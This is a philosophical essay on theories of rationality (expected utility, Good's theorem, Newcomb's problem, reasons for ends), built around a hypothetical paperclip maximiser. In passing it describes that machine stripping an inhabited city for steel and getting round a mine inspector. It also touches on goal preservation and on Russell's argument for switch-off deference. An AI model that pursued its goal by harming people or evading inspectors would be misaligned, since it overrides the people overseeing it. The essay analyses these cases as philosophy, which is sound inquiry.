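| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
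|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Option 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Option 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Option 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer option 2 to option 1 because option 2 is a sure thing, but prefer option 3 to option 4, where they may get nothing either way. These preferences violate independence. Within each pair, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, and without those tickets option 1 is the same as option 3, and option 2 the same as option 4. No utility function for money fits both preferences, but many of the people who have them don't think they need correcting.

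The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality". It lists risk aversion of this kind, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and infinite value as challenges to the theory. Infinite value is a problem for a machine that maximises the expected number of paperclips. Suppose a gamble gives it 2 paperclips if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected total, so the total is infinite. The machine would give up any finite stock of paperclips to play, although half the time it would win only 2.

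Even if the axioms are correct, they leave much open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as "a minimal account of rationality" that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. A machine can satisfy every axiom while being certain, for no reason, that method B will work. It can also satisfy them whether it wants paperclips or wants to destroy them. Thoma observes that the theory rules out some combinations of preferences but no particular end. If some ends are irrational in themselves, decision theory can only be part of a theory of practical rationality.

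Utilities also can't be used to compare how strongly different agents want things, because each agent's scale has its own arbitrary unit. Even if the maximiser gives a world full of paperclips a utility of a billion and the people of a city give their own survival a utility of 1, it doesn't follow that the maximiser wants the paperclips more than the people want to survive.

### What a test is worth

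So far the maximiser has had to choose between its two methods using only its current beliefs. Suppose it can first run a free and perfectly reliable test of whether method B will work. For each plan, the table shows the number of paperclips it would produce in each possibility, multiplied by the probability of that possibility.

| | B would work (0.4) | B would fail (0.6) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
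| Use A | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Use B | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Test, then choose | 80 | 60 | 140 |

With the test, the machine uses B when B works and A when it doesn't. It can expect 140 paperclips instead of 100, so the test is worth 40. If the test uses up 30 paperclips, the machine should run it. If the test uses up 50, the machine can expect only 90 after testing, so it should use A without testing.

A less reliable test is worth less, and may be worth nothing. Suppose the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not B works. The machine would use B after a good result and A after a bad one, and could expect 120 paperclips, so the test is worth 20. Now suppose the test is right only 60% of the time. A good result would raise B's chance of working from 0.4 to 0.5, which would only bring B's expected output up to 100 paperclips, the same as A's. The machine may as well use A whatever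 the result, so the test is worth nothing, even though the machine would learn something about B.

The machine must also weigh the paperclips it gives up for a test against the benefit from every use of the result. If it has to pick one method for a thousand batches of wire, and B works either on all of them or on none, then the perfect test is worth 40,000 paperclips, and giving up 50 for it is trivial.

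### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good generalised this reasoning in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains the puzzle Good was trying to solve. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse's probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it differs from its probability given that and many other facts. On the view of probability Ayer was criticising, both figures are correct, because each states how strongly a body of evidence supports the same conclusion. The puzzle is why a gambler should prefer the figure based on more evidence.

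I. J. Good proved that when evidence is free, the expected utility of looking at it before choosing is at least as high as that of choosing straight away. It is strictly higher if the agent gives some chance to a result that would give another option higher expected utility than her original choice.

The table of paperclips contains the main idea of the proof. A machine that chooses without testing has to pick one row, A or B, and take both its entries. A machine that tests first can take the larger entry in each column. The largest entries from each column must add up to at least as much as any single row. In symbols, where f(j, k) is what action j contributes if the test has result k:

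Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Others saw this before Good. Torsell traces a closely related argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note. Good held that consulting what one already knows is itself a kind of observation, and usually one that takes very little effort, so his argument also applies to Ayer's gambler, who already has the extra evidence and only needs a reason to use it.

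Learning can still turn out badly. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to go outside, who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in the sun, 6 in the wind and 1 in the rain, or 7 on average, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so she goes, but it is windy, and she ends up 2 units worse off than if she had learned nothing. The theorem shows that good outcomes outweigh bad ones like this when she weights them all by her own probabilities beforehand.

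It also depends on several assumptions:

- The evidence costs nothing that the agent cares about, including time.
- Whatever she learns is true.
- The possible results are mutually exclusive and cover every case, as when a thermometer gives exactly one reading.
- She will update by conditionalising, which means that her new probability for a hypothesis will be her old probability for it given the evidence.
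- She will then maximise expected utility.

Cost is the easiest to handle because one can subtract it, as in the paperclip test. Pettigrew points out that the agent also needn't know in advance which decision she will face, as long as she updates on that too when she finds out.

The third assumption matters more than it may seem to, as another of Pettigrew's examples shows. A handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will answer "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You can then take a gamble that gains 3 units if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Without asking, you would refuse, since the gamble loses a third of a unit on average. But if you take the owner's answer at face value, either answer raises your probability of teal to a half, and you would accept. You do better not to ask, because asking always leads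 you to accept a gamble that loses on average.

The mistake is to take the answer literally. Anyone who knows how the owner answers can work out that "teal or ochre" means ochre and refuse the gamble in that case, which makes asking worthwhile. So this kind of exception mainly concerns agents who can't tell exactly what they have learned, such as someone reading the time from a clock face without marks. A maximiser with imperfect sensors could be one of them.

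There are also exceptions for agents who do not maximise expected utility. Suppose someone with Allais's preferences can find out for free whether her ticket is one of the first 34. If it isn't, her choice makes no difference. If it is, option 1 becomes the same as option 3 and option 2 the same as option 4, so she will choose the same way between 1 and 2 as between 3 and 4. In one of these choices, she will pick the option she would have turned down without the information, so she would pay not to have it. Pettigrew shows that some people who dislike gambling on unknown odds are in the same position.

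Wheeler describes it as Bayesian lore that such exceptions merely hide a cost of learning. This seems forced in the Allais case, since the agent pays nothing to look and is bothered by what she would go on to choose. Another response is that preferences that make people pay to stay ignorant are irrational. That is harder to accept when an agent has imprecise probabilities because her evidence is too thin to support exact ones. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele find it compelling both that such agents can be rational and that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence. They show that Good's theorem does not hold for these agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose.

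### Learning that pays

For a maximiser that meets Good's conditions, pursuing its goal already requires a great deal of intellectual growth. It has reason to study metallurgy, physics and economics, to look for mistakes in its own reasoning, and to welcome criticism of its plans from anyone who might be right, because a lazy or dogmatic maximiser would make fewer paperclips. The objection that the optimal-pursuit definition describes a narrow-minded agent is therefore partly wrong, since the machine may be more curious about most subjects than any human scientist.

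But the maximiser has reason to learn something only if doing so is worth more than what it gives up. Pettigrew notes that gathering evidence takes time one could have spent on something else, such as making a sandwich. While the maximiser is in the laboratory, it can't work on the wire. Thinking takes time too, and working through all five steps of the procedure for every decision would take far too long, as Simon's travelling salesman illustrates. According to Thoma, the philosopher James Joyce holds that an agent can rationally use a simplified model of a decision if she has good reason to believe that the full model would give the same answer. Thoma adds that an agent might reasonably accept a slightly worse answer to deliberate less.

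The 60% test shows that knowledge can be valuable for its own sake even when it has no practical value. Pettigrew presents a theorem by the philosopher Graham Oddie that parallels Good's but concerns the accuracy of beliefs instead of the success of choices. Under similar assumptions, an agent never expects free evidence to make her beliefs less accurate, and very often expects it to make them more accurate. Someone who simply wanted to know about method B would therefore welcome the 60% test, even though the maximiser wouldn't give up any paperclips for it.

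The same reasoning applies to whether paperclips are worth making, which many people would consider the most important question the machine could investigate. The machine might study ethics to predict how people will vote on steel exports. But suppose it could get a perfectly reliable answer to the question of what is worth pursuing, and the answer had no other use. Its utility function would still score outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, so the same actions would come out best whatever the answer was, and by the machine's own calculation the answer would have no value. Good's theorem holds the utility function fixed, and an inquiry that might change the function itself raises the separate problem of goal preservation.

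Under the optimal-pursuit definition, the maximiser isn't irrational for failing to investigate whether paperclips matter, even if that is a fault of some other kind. It would be less rational if it gave up paperclips to find out, unless it had another end that the answer could serve.

### Is rationality winning?

Yudkowsky's slogan for the optimal-pursuit definition, which he explained in *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009), grew out of Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, you may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A being called Omega, which has predicted choices correctly 99 times out of 100, has already predicted yours. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

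The formula for expected utility gives two answers, depending on which probabilities go into it. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each state given that the agent makes a particular choice. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so it has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theorists count only what the choice can cause. The million is already there or not, and either way taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more.

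Yudkowsky says that taking both boxes is the dominant answer in philosophy, and rejects it. People who take both boxes reliably leave with less money, and he thinks they should not take comfort in having been reasonable. He writes that if an "irrational" agent systematically and predictably does better than you, "then it is time to reconsider what you think is 'rational'".

This doesn't settle the puzzle, because the two sides disagree about what counts as winning. One-boxers compare people who take one box with people who take both. Two-boxers compare what a person got with what the same person would have got from the same boxes by choosing differently, and by that comparison every one-boxer gave up $1,000. Wanting as much money as possible doesn't determine which comparison to use. Pettigrew reports that Good's theorem fails for the standard form of evidential decision theory but holds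 for a certain kind of causal theory, which gives the two-boxers some support, though one-boxers can reply that they care more about getting the million than about satisfying the theorem.

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post also objected that a rational agent can still lose, as the maximiser does if it uses A when B would have worked. The word "systematized" is meant to deal with this. Another reader imagined an Omega that fills the opaque box only if you are irrational. If rationality is simply whatever wins, nobody could consistently say who would get the money. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he should have used more technical language. He now treats how much someone is winning as a check on how rational they can claim to have been.

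The LessWrong essay *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* criticises the slogan on practical grounds. Many people win by copying their neighbours and working hard, while learning to sort good advice from bad can take years and may not prove worthwhile. General success in life is also a poor measure of whether someone's thinking has improved, because so much of it depends on luck and circumstance. The essay instead defines rationality as the study and skill of finding ways of thinking that lead to better beliefs and decisions. These are most useful where information is scarce and common wisdom isn't good enough.

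One reader of the essay replied that if copying the neighbours works best, then copying them is rational. The reader and the essay are both right, because the reader is judging a choice and the essay is about a skill. Good's framework covers both. Learning to reason better is one more test that an agent can run, and it sometimes takes more effort than it is worth.

In *Winning isn't enough*, AI safety researchers DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) make a more fundamental criticism. People often propose choosing between rival norms of belief and decision by seeing which one wins. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider four things "winning" could mean and argue that none of them narrows the choice much.

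Winning might mean avoiding strategies that are certain to leave you worse off than some alternative. This rules out being a money pump, but very little else. If one maximiser gives method B a chance of 0.4 and another gives it 0.6, they will choose different methods, but neither faces a certain loss. Even an agent with imprecise probabilities can avoid certain losses if it follows a suitable rule.

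An agent might count as choosing the best means if it does well in the long run by trying many strategies and keeping the ones that succeed. This standard doesn't help an agent that gets only one attempt or can't observe the results it cares about. For example, a machine can't rely on trial and error if its first mistake could destroy all its factories.

A rational way of choosing might be one that has worked well in the past. But a track record is a good guide only if whatever produced the earlier successes is still at work, and judging that requires other beliefs. For example, trusting your gut may work well for judging people but badly for picking shares. If past success must also justify those other beliefs, each justification requires further beliefs, without end.

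Finally, it might mean recommending what already seems sensible. DiGiovanni and Clifton reply that someone who judges actions by their consequences can't also judge a decision rule by whether its recommendations feel right.

They conclude that people need principles they accept for some reason other than performance, such as Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. This seems correct, but it affects the optimal-pursuit definition less than the slogan. The definition includes the words "given its beliefs", so it isn't meant to supply the beliefs. But wanting paperclips, even with perfect consistency, doesn't determine which means to take, because the maximiser also needs standards for what to believe before the evidence comes in, and it cannot get them all from its goal.

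### Does everything maximise something?

Another objection is that the optimal-pursuit definition counts everything as rational. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the history of the world in which the agent behaves exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The agent maximises this function perfectly. The guest in the burning hotel and a stone each maximise such a function too, so calling something rational in this sense tells us nothing about it.

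The axioms do not obviously help, because one can avoid violating them by describing the options more finely. The machine that went in circles between brass, copper and steel violated transitivity. But if brass offered in place of copper and brass offered in place of steel count as different options, the machine has four options in a transitive order, with one kind of brass at the bottom and the other at the top. Since this redescription seems to work for any circle, no one's preferences would ever violate the axioms.

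Describing options more finely is sometimes justified. A dinner guest may leave the largest slice of cake but take that same slice if the host brings out a larger one. Her preferences make sense once we add that she doesn't want to look greedy. So we need a rule about which differences between options count, and Thoma sets out three proposals.

Broome's rule is that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Wanting to avoid looking greedy passes this test, but caring about which item the brass replaced in the offer presumably fails. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposes that two outcomes differ only if they differ in some quality the agent cares about, where caring means more than preferring one outcome to the other. Dreier holds that they differ whenever the agent actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances.

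Dreier's rule is the most permissive and does the least to answer the objection, because it counts two kinds of brass as different if the machine really would pay to swap one for the other. Broome's rule is a real constraint, but anyone who adopts it must already know which preferences are rational. That is a judgement about ends, which the optimal-pursuit definition was meant to avoid. Pettit's rule suits the definition best. The maximiser cares only about the number of paperclips, so two offers of brass that lead to the same number count as the same, and trading them in a circle is clearly a mistake.

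But Pettit's rule works only if there are facts about what an agent cares about beyond the pattern of its choices. Thoma distinguishes two views. Realists hold that utility measures something real, such as the strength of a desire, which an agent can fail to act on. Constructivists hold that a utility function is only a convenient summary of preferences. For a constructivist, the advice to maximise expected utility is rather odd, because an agent that satisfies the axioms need only act on the preferences it already has, and an agent that violates them has no utility function to maximise. Constructivists therefore tend to treat expected utility theory as an account of coherent preferences rather than of taking the means to one's ends.

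Constructivists and realists can disagree about a machine whose end is to make paperclips but which, because of a fault, consistently turns all its wire into staples. Its choices satisfy every axiom, so a constructivist who goes only by those choices would have to call it a flawless staple maximiser. A realist can call it a paperclip maximiser that is failing badly, if something besides its output shows what its end is. For example, its plans might mention only paperclips, and it might repair the fault as soon as it noticed the staples.

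The optimal-pursuit definition needs the realist's description. Without it, we would infer an agent's end from whatever the agent does, which is the mistake Korsgaard found in Hume.

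## Judging ends by the reasons for them

Suppose we know that the machine's end is to make paperclips. We then have nothing more to ask about that end under the optimal-pursuit definition, but the reasons-based definition still requires us to ask whether there is good reason to pursue it.

A reason in this sense is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. Philosophers call it a normative reason, to distinguish it from a motivating reason, which explains why somebody acted. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, gives the example of someone about to jump into a frozen canal. The ice is a reason not to jump, but it doesn't motivate him because he hasn't noticed it.

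The jumper isn't irrational, so the definition needs a limit. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a similar case of Broome's, in which Lois has no idea that her fish contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but eating it wouldn't make her irrational. Defenders of the reasons-based definition therefore hold that rationality only requires people to respond to the reasons that their evidence makes available. This limit might excuse a maximiser that had never come across evidence that people matter, but it is less likely to excuse one that has read all of moral philosophy.

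### Where reasons come from

The definition's implications for the maximiser depend on where reasons come from. On the best-known desire-based theory, a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her desires, and that desire is the source of the reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), two people are wondering whether to eat at a place that serves onion rings the size of doughnuts. On this theory, the onion rings give someone a reason to go only if going would serve one of her desires.

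On a desire-based theory, the maximiser has no reason to spare a city, because sparing it would not serve anything the maximiser wants. It already responds perfectly to every reason it has, so it counts as rational if we combine this theory with the reasons-based definition. It also counts as rational on the optimal-pursuit definition. To find fault with its end, we need a value-based theory, on which some things are worth pursuing and others aren't, whatever anyone wants. An agent can then be mistaken about an end, however much it wants it.

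The usual argument for the desire-based theory, which many readers attribute to Bernard Williams, has two premises. The first is that someone has a reason to do something only if she could be motivated to do it. The second is that nobody can be motivated without a desire. The first premise fits the case of the unnoticed ice, because the jumper would have been motivated to stop if he had seen it. But many philosophers reject the second premise because they think a belief about what is right can motivate a person by itself. Anyone who thinks the maximiser has a reason to spare the city, even though nothing could ever motivate it to do so, rejects the first.

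The main argument against the desire-based theory is that it conflicts with two common beliefs about morality. One is that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they want. The other is that if an act is wrong for someone, they have a reason not to do it. If ordering a genocide served some of Hitler's desires and frustrated none, the desire-based theory implies that he had no reason not to order it. The two beliefs imply that he did have a reason, because ordering it was wrong whatever he wanted.

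Some philosophers respond by making morality relative to each agent's motivations, and others by concluding that moral claims are systematically false. Philippa Foot instead denied that the wrongness of an act always gives a person a reason not to do it. She compared morality with etiquette. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to people who don't care about it, but it doesn't give them a reason to comply. She thought the same was true of moral rules. In her view, a man who sees no reason to obey them "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", and he needn't be irrational either, because to be irrational is to defeat one's own purposes.

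Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, replies that this argument uses "irrational" in two senses. If there were reasons to be moral, then ignoring them would be irrational in the sense of failing to respond to reasons. But Foot shows only that the villain isn't irrational in the other sense, that of having attitudes that don't fit together. Worsnip finds the same mistake in Williams, who thought it was "bluff" to call a cruel or selfish man irrational. Worsnip's reply seems right, but it only removes an objection to reasons that don't depend on desires, and doesn't show that such reasons exist.

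Value-based theories also let an agent learn whether an end is worth pursuing from what it requires. Suppose a college can improve its policy only by killing an old don who blocks every change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may be a strong reason against improving the policy. Similarly, even if paperclips are worth something, an agent that discovers it must strip an inhabited city to make as many as possible has a reason not to pursue that end. The maximiser has made this discovery but treats it only as information about where to find steel.

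### Radios, mud and Tuesdays

Value theorists usually use examples of very odd desires to persuade people that wanting something is not enough to give them a reason to pursue it.

Warren Quinn's essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) describes a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he doesn't think there is anything good about a radio's being on. Quinn argues that this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on a radio, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. If a desire is only a disposition to bring something about, desires don't give anyone reasons. Quinn thinks reasons have to do instead with what is good about the things people want.

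A desire theorist can reply that the man has a compulsion rather than a desire. People who want something usually enjoy the thought of it and keep noticing points in its favour, and the radio man does neither. This reply may save the theory for human beings, but it doesn't obviously show that the maximiser has any reasons. A machine that steers towards the outcomes that rank highest on its utility function needn't enjoy anything or see anything good in paperclips, and if it doesn't, it is in the same position as the radio man, except that it plans further ahead.

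In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he answers that he just wants it. Anscombe thinks we would go on asking what is desirable about the mud. Perhaps it symbolizes something, or he would like something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion, we no longer understand what he means by saying he wants it.

Anscombe's point is about what counts as wanting, so it doesn't show that the man is irrational. The maximiser is in much the same position. People want paperclips to hold paper together, but the machine doesn't make them for that purpose. If Anscombe is right, perhaps we shouldn't say that it *wants* paperclips. But the machine would be just as dangerous to the city if we stopped using the word, and assuming that it is aiming at paperclips would still be the easiest way to predict what it will do next.

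Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is harder to explain away, because what the man wants is clear enough. He cares equally about pleasure and pain in every part of his future, except that he is indifferent to them on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain next Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony as much as anyone would. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that somebody else will feel it. All his beliefs can be true, and his preferences at any given moment can satisfy the axioms of decision theory. Parfit still thinks he is irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less.

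Williams would have to disagree. *Internal and external reasons* (Harrison and Craig, 1998) explains that, for him, people have a reason to give the distant future as much weight as the near future only if they happen to have a prudent psychology. Presumably he would also say that whether they have a reason to care about what happens to them on future Tuesdays depends on their psychology.

The Tuesday man differs from the maximiser in two ways. He makes an arbitrary exception to something he cares about, and he is the one who will suffer for it. The maximiser gives every paperclip the same weight whatever day it is made, and it will never regret its plans. Someone could therefore agree with Parfit about Tuesdays without finding a similar fault in the maximiser. But if Parfit is right, a preference can be irrational even when the agent has no false beliefs and doesn't contradict itself, so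 the maximiser's preference for paperclips might be irrational too.

### Coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street argues that people like this need not be making any mistake. In her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she invites readers to imagine Parfit's man in more detail. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell describes and answers her argument in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

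We could imagine that the man's attitude changes at midnight, as Parfit's description suggests. On Monday he books an agonising operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it, almost as if a different agent had taken over his body for the day. If we object to Monday's plan, it may be because it is cruel to his Tuesday self, which is a moral complaint and doesn't show that his Monday self is irrational.

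Street's other version of the man, Indy, doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even when Tuesday comes. He stays detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. Since he hardly suffers, it seems sensible of him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell objects that Indy's preferences may have nothing to do with Tuesdays as such. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. We can test whether he is really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays by offering him a choice between intense suffering next Tuesday and moderate suffering next Wednesday. A machine will produce the experiences and keep him from detaching himself, if necessary by convincing him on Tuesday that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, but if he chooses Tuesday, he looks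 as irrational as Parfit thought.

This is a good objection to using Indy in defence of Parfit's man. But the verdict on someone who knowingly chooses the worse suffering rests on intuition, and Street could reply that such a person is very strange without being mistaken about anything. She thinks that what an agent has reason to do depends on what follows from the agent's own values, and that no values are correct independently of everyone's point of view. Her other eccentrics include a Caligula whose values are perfectly coherent, a man devoted to clasping his hands and another devoted to counting blades of grass. Unlike Fogal and Worsnip's Talia, the grass counter has no other concerns that conflict with the counting, so he is a closer match for the maximiser.

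Street also argues against people who insist that the eccentrics are wrong, and Chappell quotes and discusses her argument in *Moral lottery* (2011). According to Street, there are countless coherent sets of values, and other causes might have led us to hold any of them. Someone who thinks that only a few are correct, and that hers happens to be among them, is like someone who is sure she has won the New York Lottery when all she knows is that she entered.

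Chappell agrees that, on his view, people are lucky to have roughly the right values, but he denies that their values are probably wrong. Lottery tickets have equal chances because of how the draw works, but no draw decided whether pain is bad, so we needn't treat the view that pain is good in itself as being as likely as the view that it is bad in itself. Chappell also cites Parfit's comparison to a clock. Nobody could show that a clock is right without assuming something about the time, but that doesn't count against the clock.

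A maximiser that believed paperclips were valuable could defend itself in the same way. It needn't consider human values as likely to be correct as its own, and it could point out that nobody can check a clock's accuracy without assuming something about the time. In reply to a reader, Chappell accepts that there is no neutral test of who is morally reliable. So a value theorist can consistently hold that the machine is mistaken, but may have no argument that would convince it.

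### Ends that survive reflection

Several philosophers have looked for a middle position that would let us criticise ends without first agreeing on what is valuable. They ask whether an agent would keep an end after thinking well with the right information, though they disagree about what thinking well involves.

For Williams, an agent has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from the motivations he already has. The man with the glass of petrol would put it down if he knew what was in it, so he has no reason to drink it. Richard Brandt, writing in 1979, tests desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person vividly and repeatedly confronts them with the relevant facts. If a woman has avoided all dogs since one bit her as a child, her aversion is irrational if dwelling on how gentle most dogs are would cure it. Otherwise it is rational, however odd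 it may look to her friends.

Different people could pass these tests with very different ends. Michael Smith, however, expects that if all agents had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires, they would end up with the same desires, wherever they had started. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, explains that Smith accepts most of Williams's account but thinks that deliberation includes making one's desires systematically justifiable. Someone who minded pain on only six days of the week would presumably look for a principle behind this exception and, finding none, give it up. Richard Joyce accepts much of Smith's theory but not his prediction of shared desires, because he thinks an agent's final desires depend on its initial ones.

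If an end survives the reflection that Williams or Brandt describes, neither has further grounds for calling it irrational. The paperclip maximiser's goal seems likely to survive. The machine has no false beliefs to lose and no other final ends to conflict with its paperclips, and its goal is already about as systematic as a goal can be. These points don't settle whether the goal would in fact survive reflection.

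Smith would be in a more awkward position, because a maximiser that kept its end after ideal reflection would be a counterexample to his prediction. He could reply that the maximiser can't have reflected fully, but then he would need some sign of full reflection other than ending up with the right desires.

Every test that appeals to what would move a fully rational agent risks becoming empty. If "fully rational" just means "moved by all one's reasons", the test can't help us find out what those reasons are. If it means something more definite, such as having true beliefs and consistent desires, agents with strange ends may still qualify. Vividly imagining next Tuesday's agony might well make a human being stop being indifferent to it, but that would be a fact about human minds, and Parfit's claim that such indifference is irrational doesn't depend on it.

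### Coherence, reasons or both

Philosophers who agree about what the maximiser ought to do may still disagree about whether failing to do it is irrational, because they disagree about whether rationality is coherence, responsiveness to reasons, or both.

T. M. Scanlon and Broome have defended the view that rationality is only coherence. One argument for this view is that rationality depends on nothing outside a person's mind. Lois would be exactly as rational if her fish were safe, but her reasons would be different, so being rational can't be the same as responding to reasons. The usual reply is that being rational is responding to available reasons, and these are the same whether or not the fish is safe because her evidence is the same.

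Most philosophers who study belief reject the coherence view. They think someone who believes in astrology against the evidence is irrational, even if all his beliefs fit together. It would be surprising if evidence mattered to the rationality of beliefs but reasons didn't matter to the rationality of ends. Still, defenders of the coherence view can agree that the maximiser ought to spare the city, without calling it irrational if it doesn't. Kiesewetter and Worsnip think it debatable how far this part of the dispute is merely about words.

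Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord hold that rationality is responsiveness to reasons, and they explain incoherence in the same terms. A person's evidence can't support both the belief that it will rain and the belief that it won't, so anyone who holds both beliefs must hold at least one without sufficient reason. A review of Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces the rise of this approach partly to the difficulty of saying why coherence matters.

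The most common objection uses the example of someone who is free to go to the supermarket or stay at home, and who knows she must cycle to get there. She intends to go but doesn't intend to cycle. Her reasons permit each of these attitudes by itself, but together they are incoherent. Lord replies that once she intends to go, her reasons change and require her to intend to cycle. Kiesewetter replies that keeping an intention she won't carry out is likely to waste her resources. Lord's reply should apply only to ends that were already permissible. Otherwise, the ruler could again give himself a reason for murder by planning to stay in power.

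Worsnip, like Fogal, distinguishes coherence from responsiveness to reasons. One argument for this distinction is that we can recognise incoherence without knowing what reasons anyone has. For example, if Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income taxes are legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief is mistaken, but they can agree that he shouldn't hold both. Similarly, people can agree that the paperclip maximiser is coherent even if they disagree about whether paperclips are worth pursuing.

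Worsnip holds that gross immorality always involves a failure to respond to reasons, unless the agent is blamelessly ignorant, but that it needn't involve incoherence. Misleading evidence about morality can excuse an agent, but "brute insensitivity to what is morally salient" can't. A maximiser that understands ethics but is unmoved by it has no such excuse, provided that morality gives it reasons at all.

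Worsnip supports the distinction with the example of Ben, who strongly wants to do nothing wrong. Ben eats meat because he believes, without good grounds, that animal suffering isn't morally weighty. Suppose he is mistaken and eating meat is wrong. Then even a desire-based theory implies that Ben has a reason not to eat it, because of that desire. Yet in one sense he isn't irrational, and Worsnip finds this as intuitive as the same claim about a villain who cares nothing for morality. A lack of reasons can't explain the intuition about Ben, but coherence explains it in both cases. So our reluctance to call a coherent villain irrational is only weak evidence that he has no reason to be good.

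*Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) questions whether the two can be kept apart when we ask what matters. It defends the idea that coherence may not matter by itself but matters as part of a larger whole, together with things like justification and following the evidence. On this view, it isn't obvious that the maximiser deserves any credit for its coherence, since it lacks much of what coherence is supposed to go with.

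*Against Coercion* (2026), a paper about aligning AI systems, instead uses "rationality" for the capacity to plan ahead in pursuit of aims, which many animals share, and "reasons-responsiveness" for the capacity to plan explicitly in terms of reasons. The paper argues that current language models have some reasons-responsiveness, because they couldn't manage demanding conversations without tracking what their users want, and that a system that can respond to other people's reasons could presumably respond to its own. But an agent can track reasons without being moved by them. The maximiser, for example, would need to understand the mine inspector's reasons very well to get round him.

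### Machines that judge their own ends

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, apply the reasons-based view to engineering. They criticise AI researchers for treating rational agency as finding efficient means to ends that somebody else has specified. They argue that a machine that takes sophisticated and efficient means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent, because it doesn't do what there is good reason to do, even though it counts as intelligent by the researchers' standard. Building such machines, they conclude, needn't be progress in AI.

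This is hard to accept as a claim about the word "intelligent". The maximiser could outdo its critics at metallurgy, chess and probably moral philosophy, and refusing to call it intelligent wouldn't make it less dangerous. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon allow for both uses by distinguishing instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving goals, from general intelligence, which includes reasoning about the goals themselves. According to Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), they think that a superintelligent machine would have both, and that its ability to reason about ethics would be enough to prevent a paperclip catastrophe. Häggström disagrees and thinks that something like it might very well happen. A machine could be able to reason about goals without its own goals depending on what it concludes.

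Wright and Sparks's argument is more interesting as a proposal about what to build. It starts from the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks the usual practice of giving an AI a fixed objective is a mistake. It is very hard to specify an objective precisely enough to avoid disaster, as King Midas found when he wished everything he touched would turn to gold. Bostrom's well-meaning programmers made the same kind of mistake with paperclips. Russell would rather build machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are.

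The uncertainty gives a machine an incentive to let people switch it off. Suppose it gives its plan a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 0.3 chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. But if it tells her the plan and she switches it off whenever the plan is bad for her, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. So the machine should leave the decision to her. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with the owner's decision as the free evidence. A machine already certain of what she wanted would gain nothing by asking.

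Wright and Sparks regard Russell's machines as an improvement because the machines reason about which ends to pursue, by trying to find out what people want. But people sometimes want things that aren't good, as Russell recognises. If everyone wanted the world filled with paperclips, a machine of Russell's kind would try to fill it. Wright and Sparks want machines to assess for themselves which ends are good, though they don't ask for the freedom that Kant thought morality requires.

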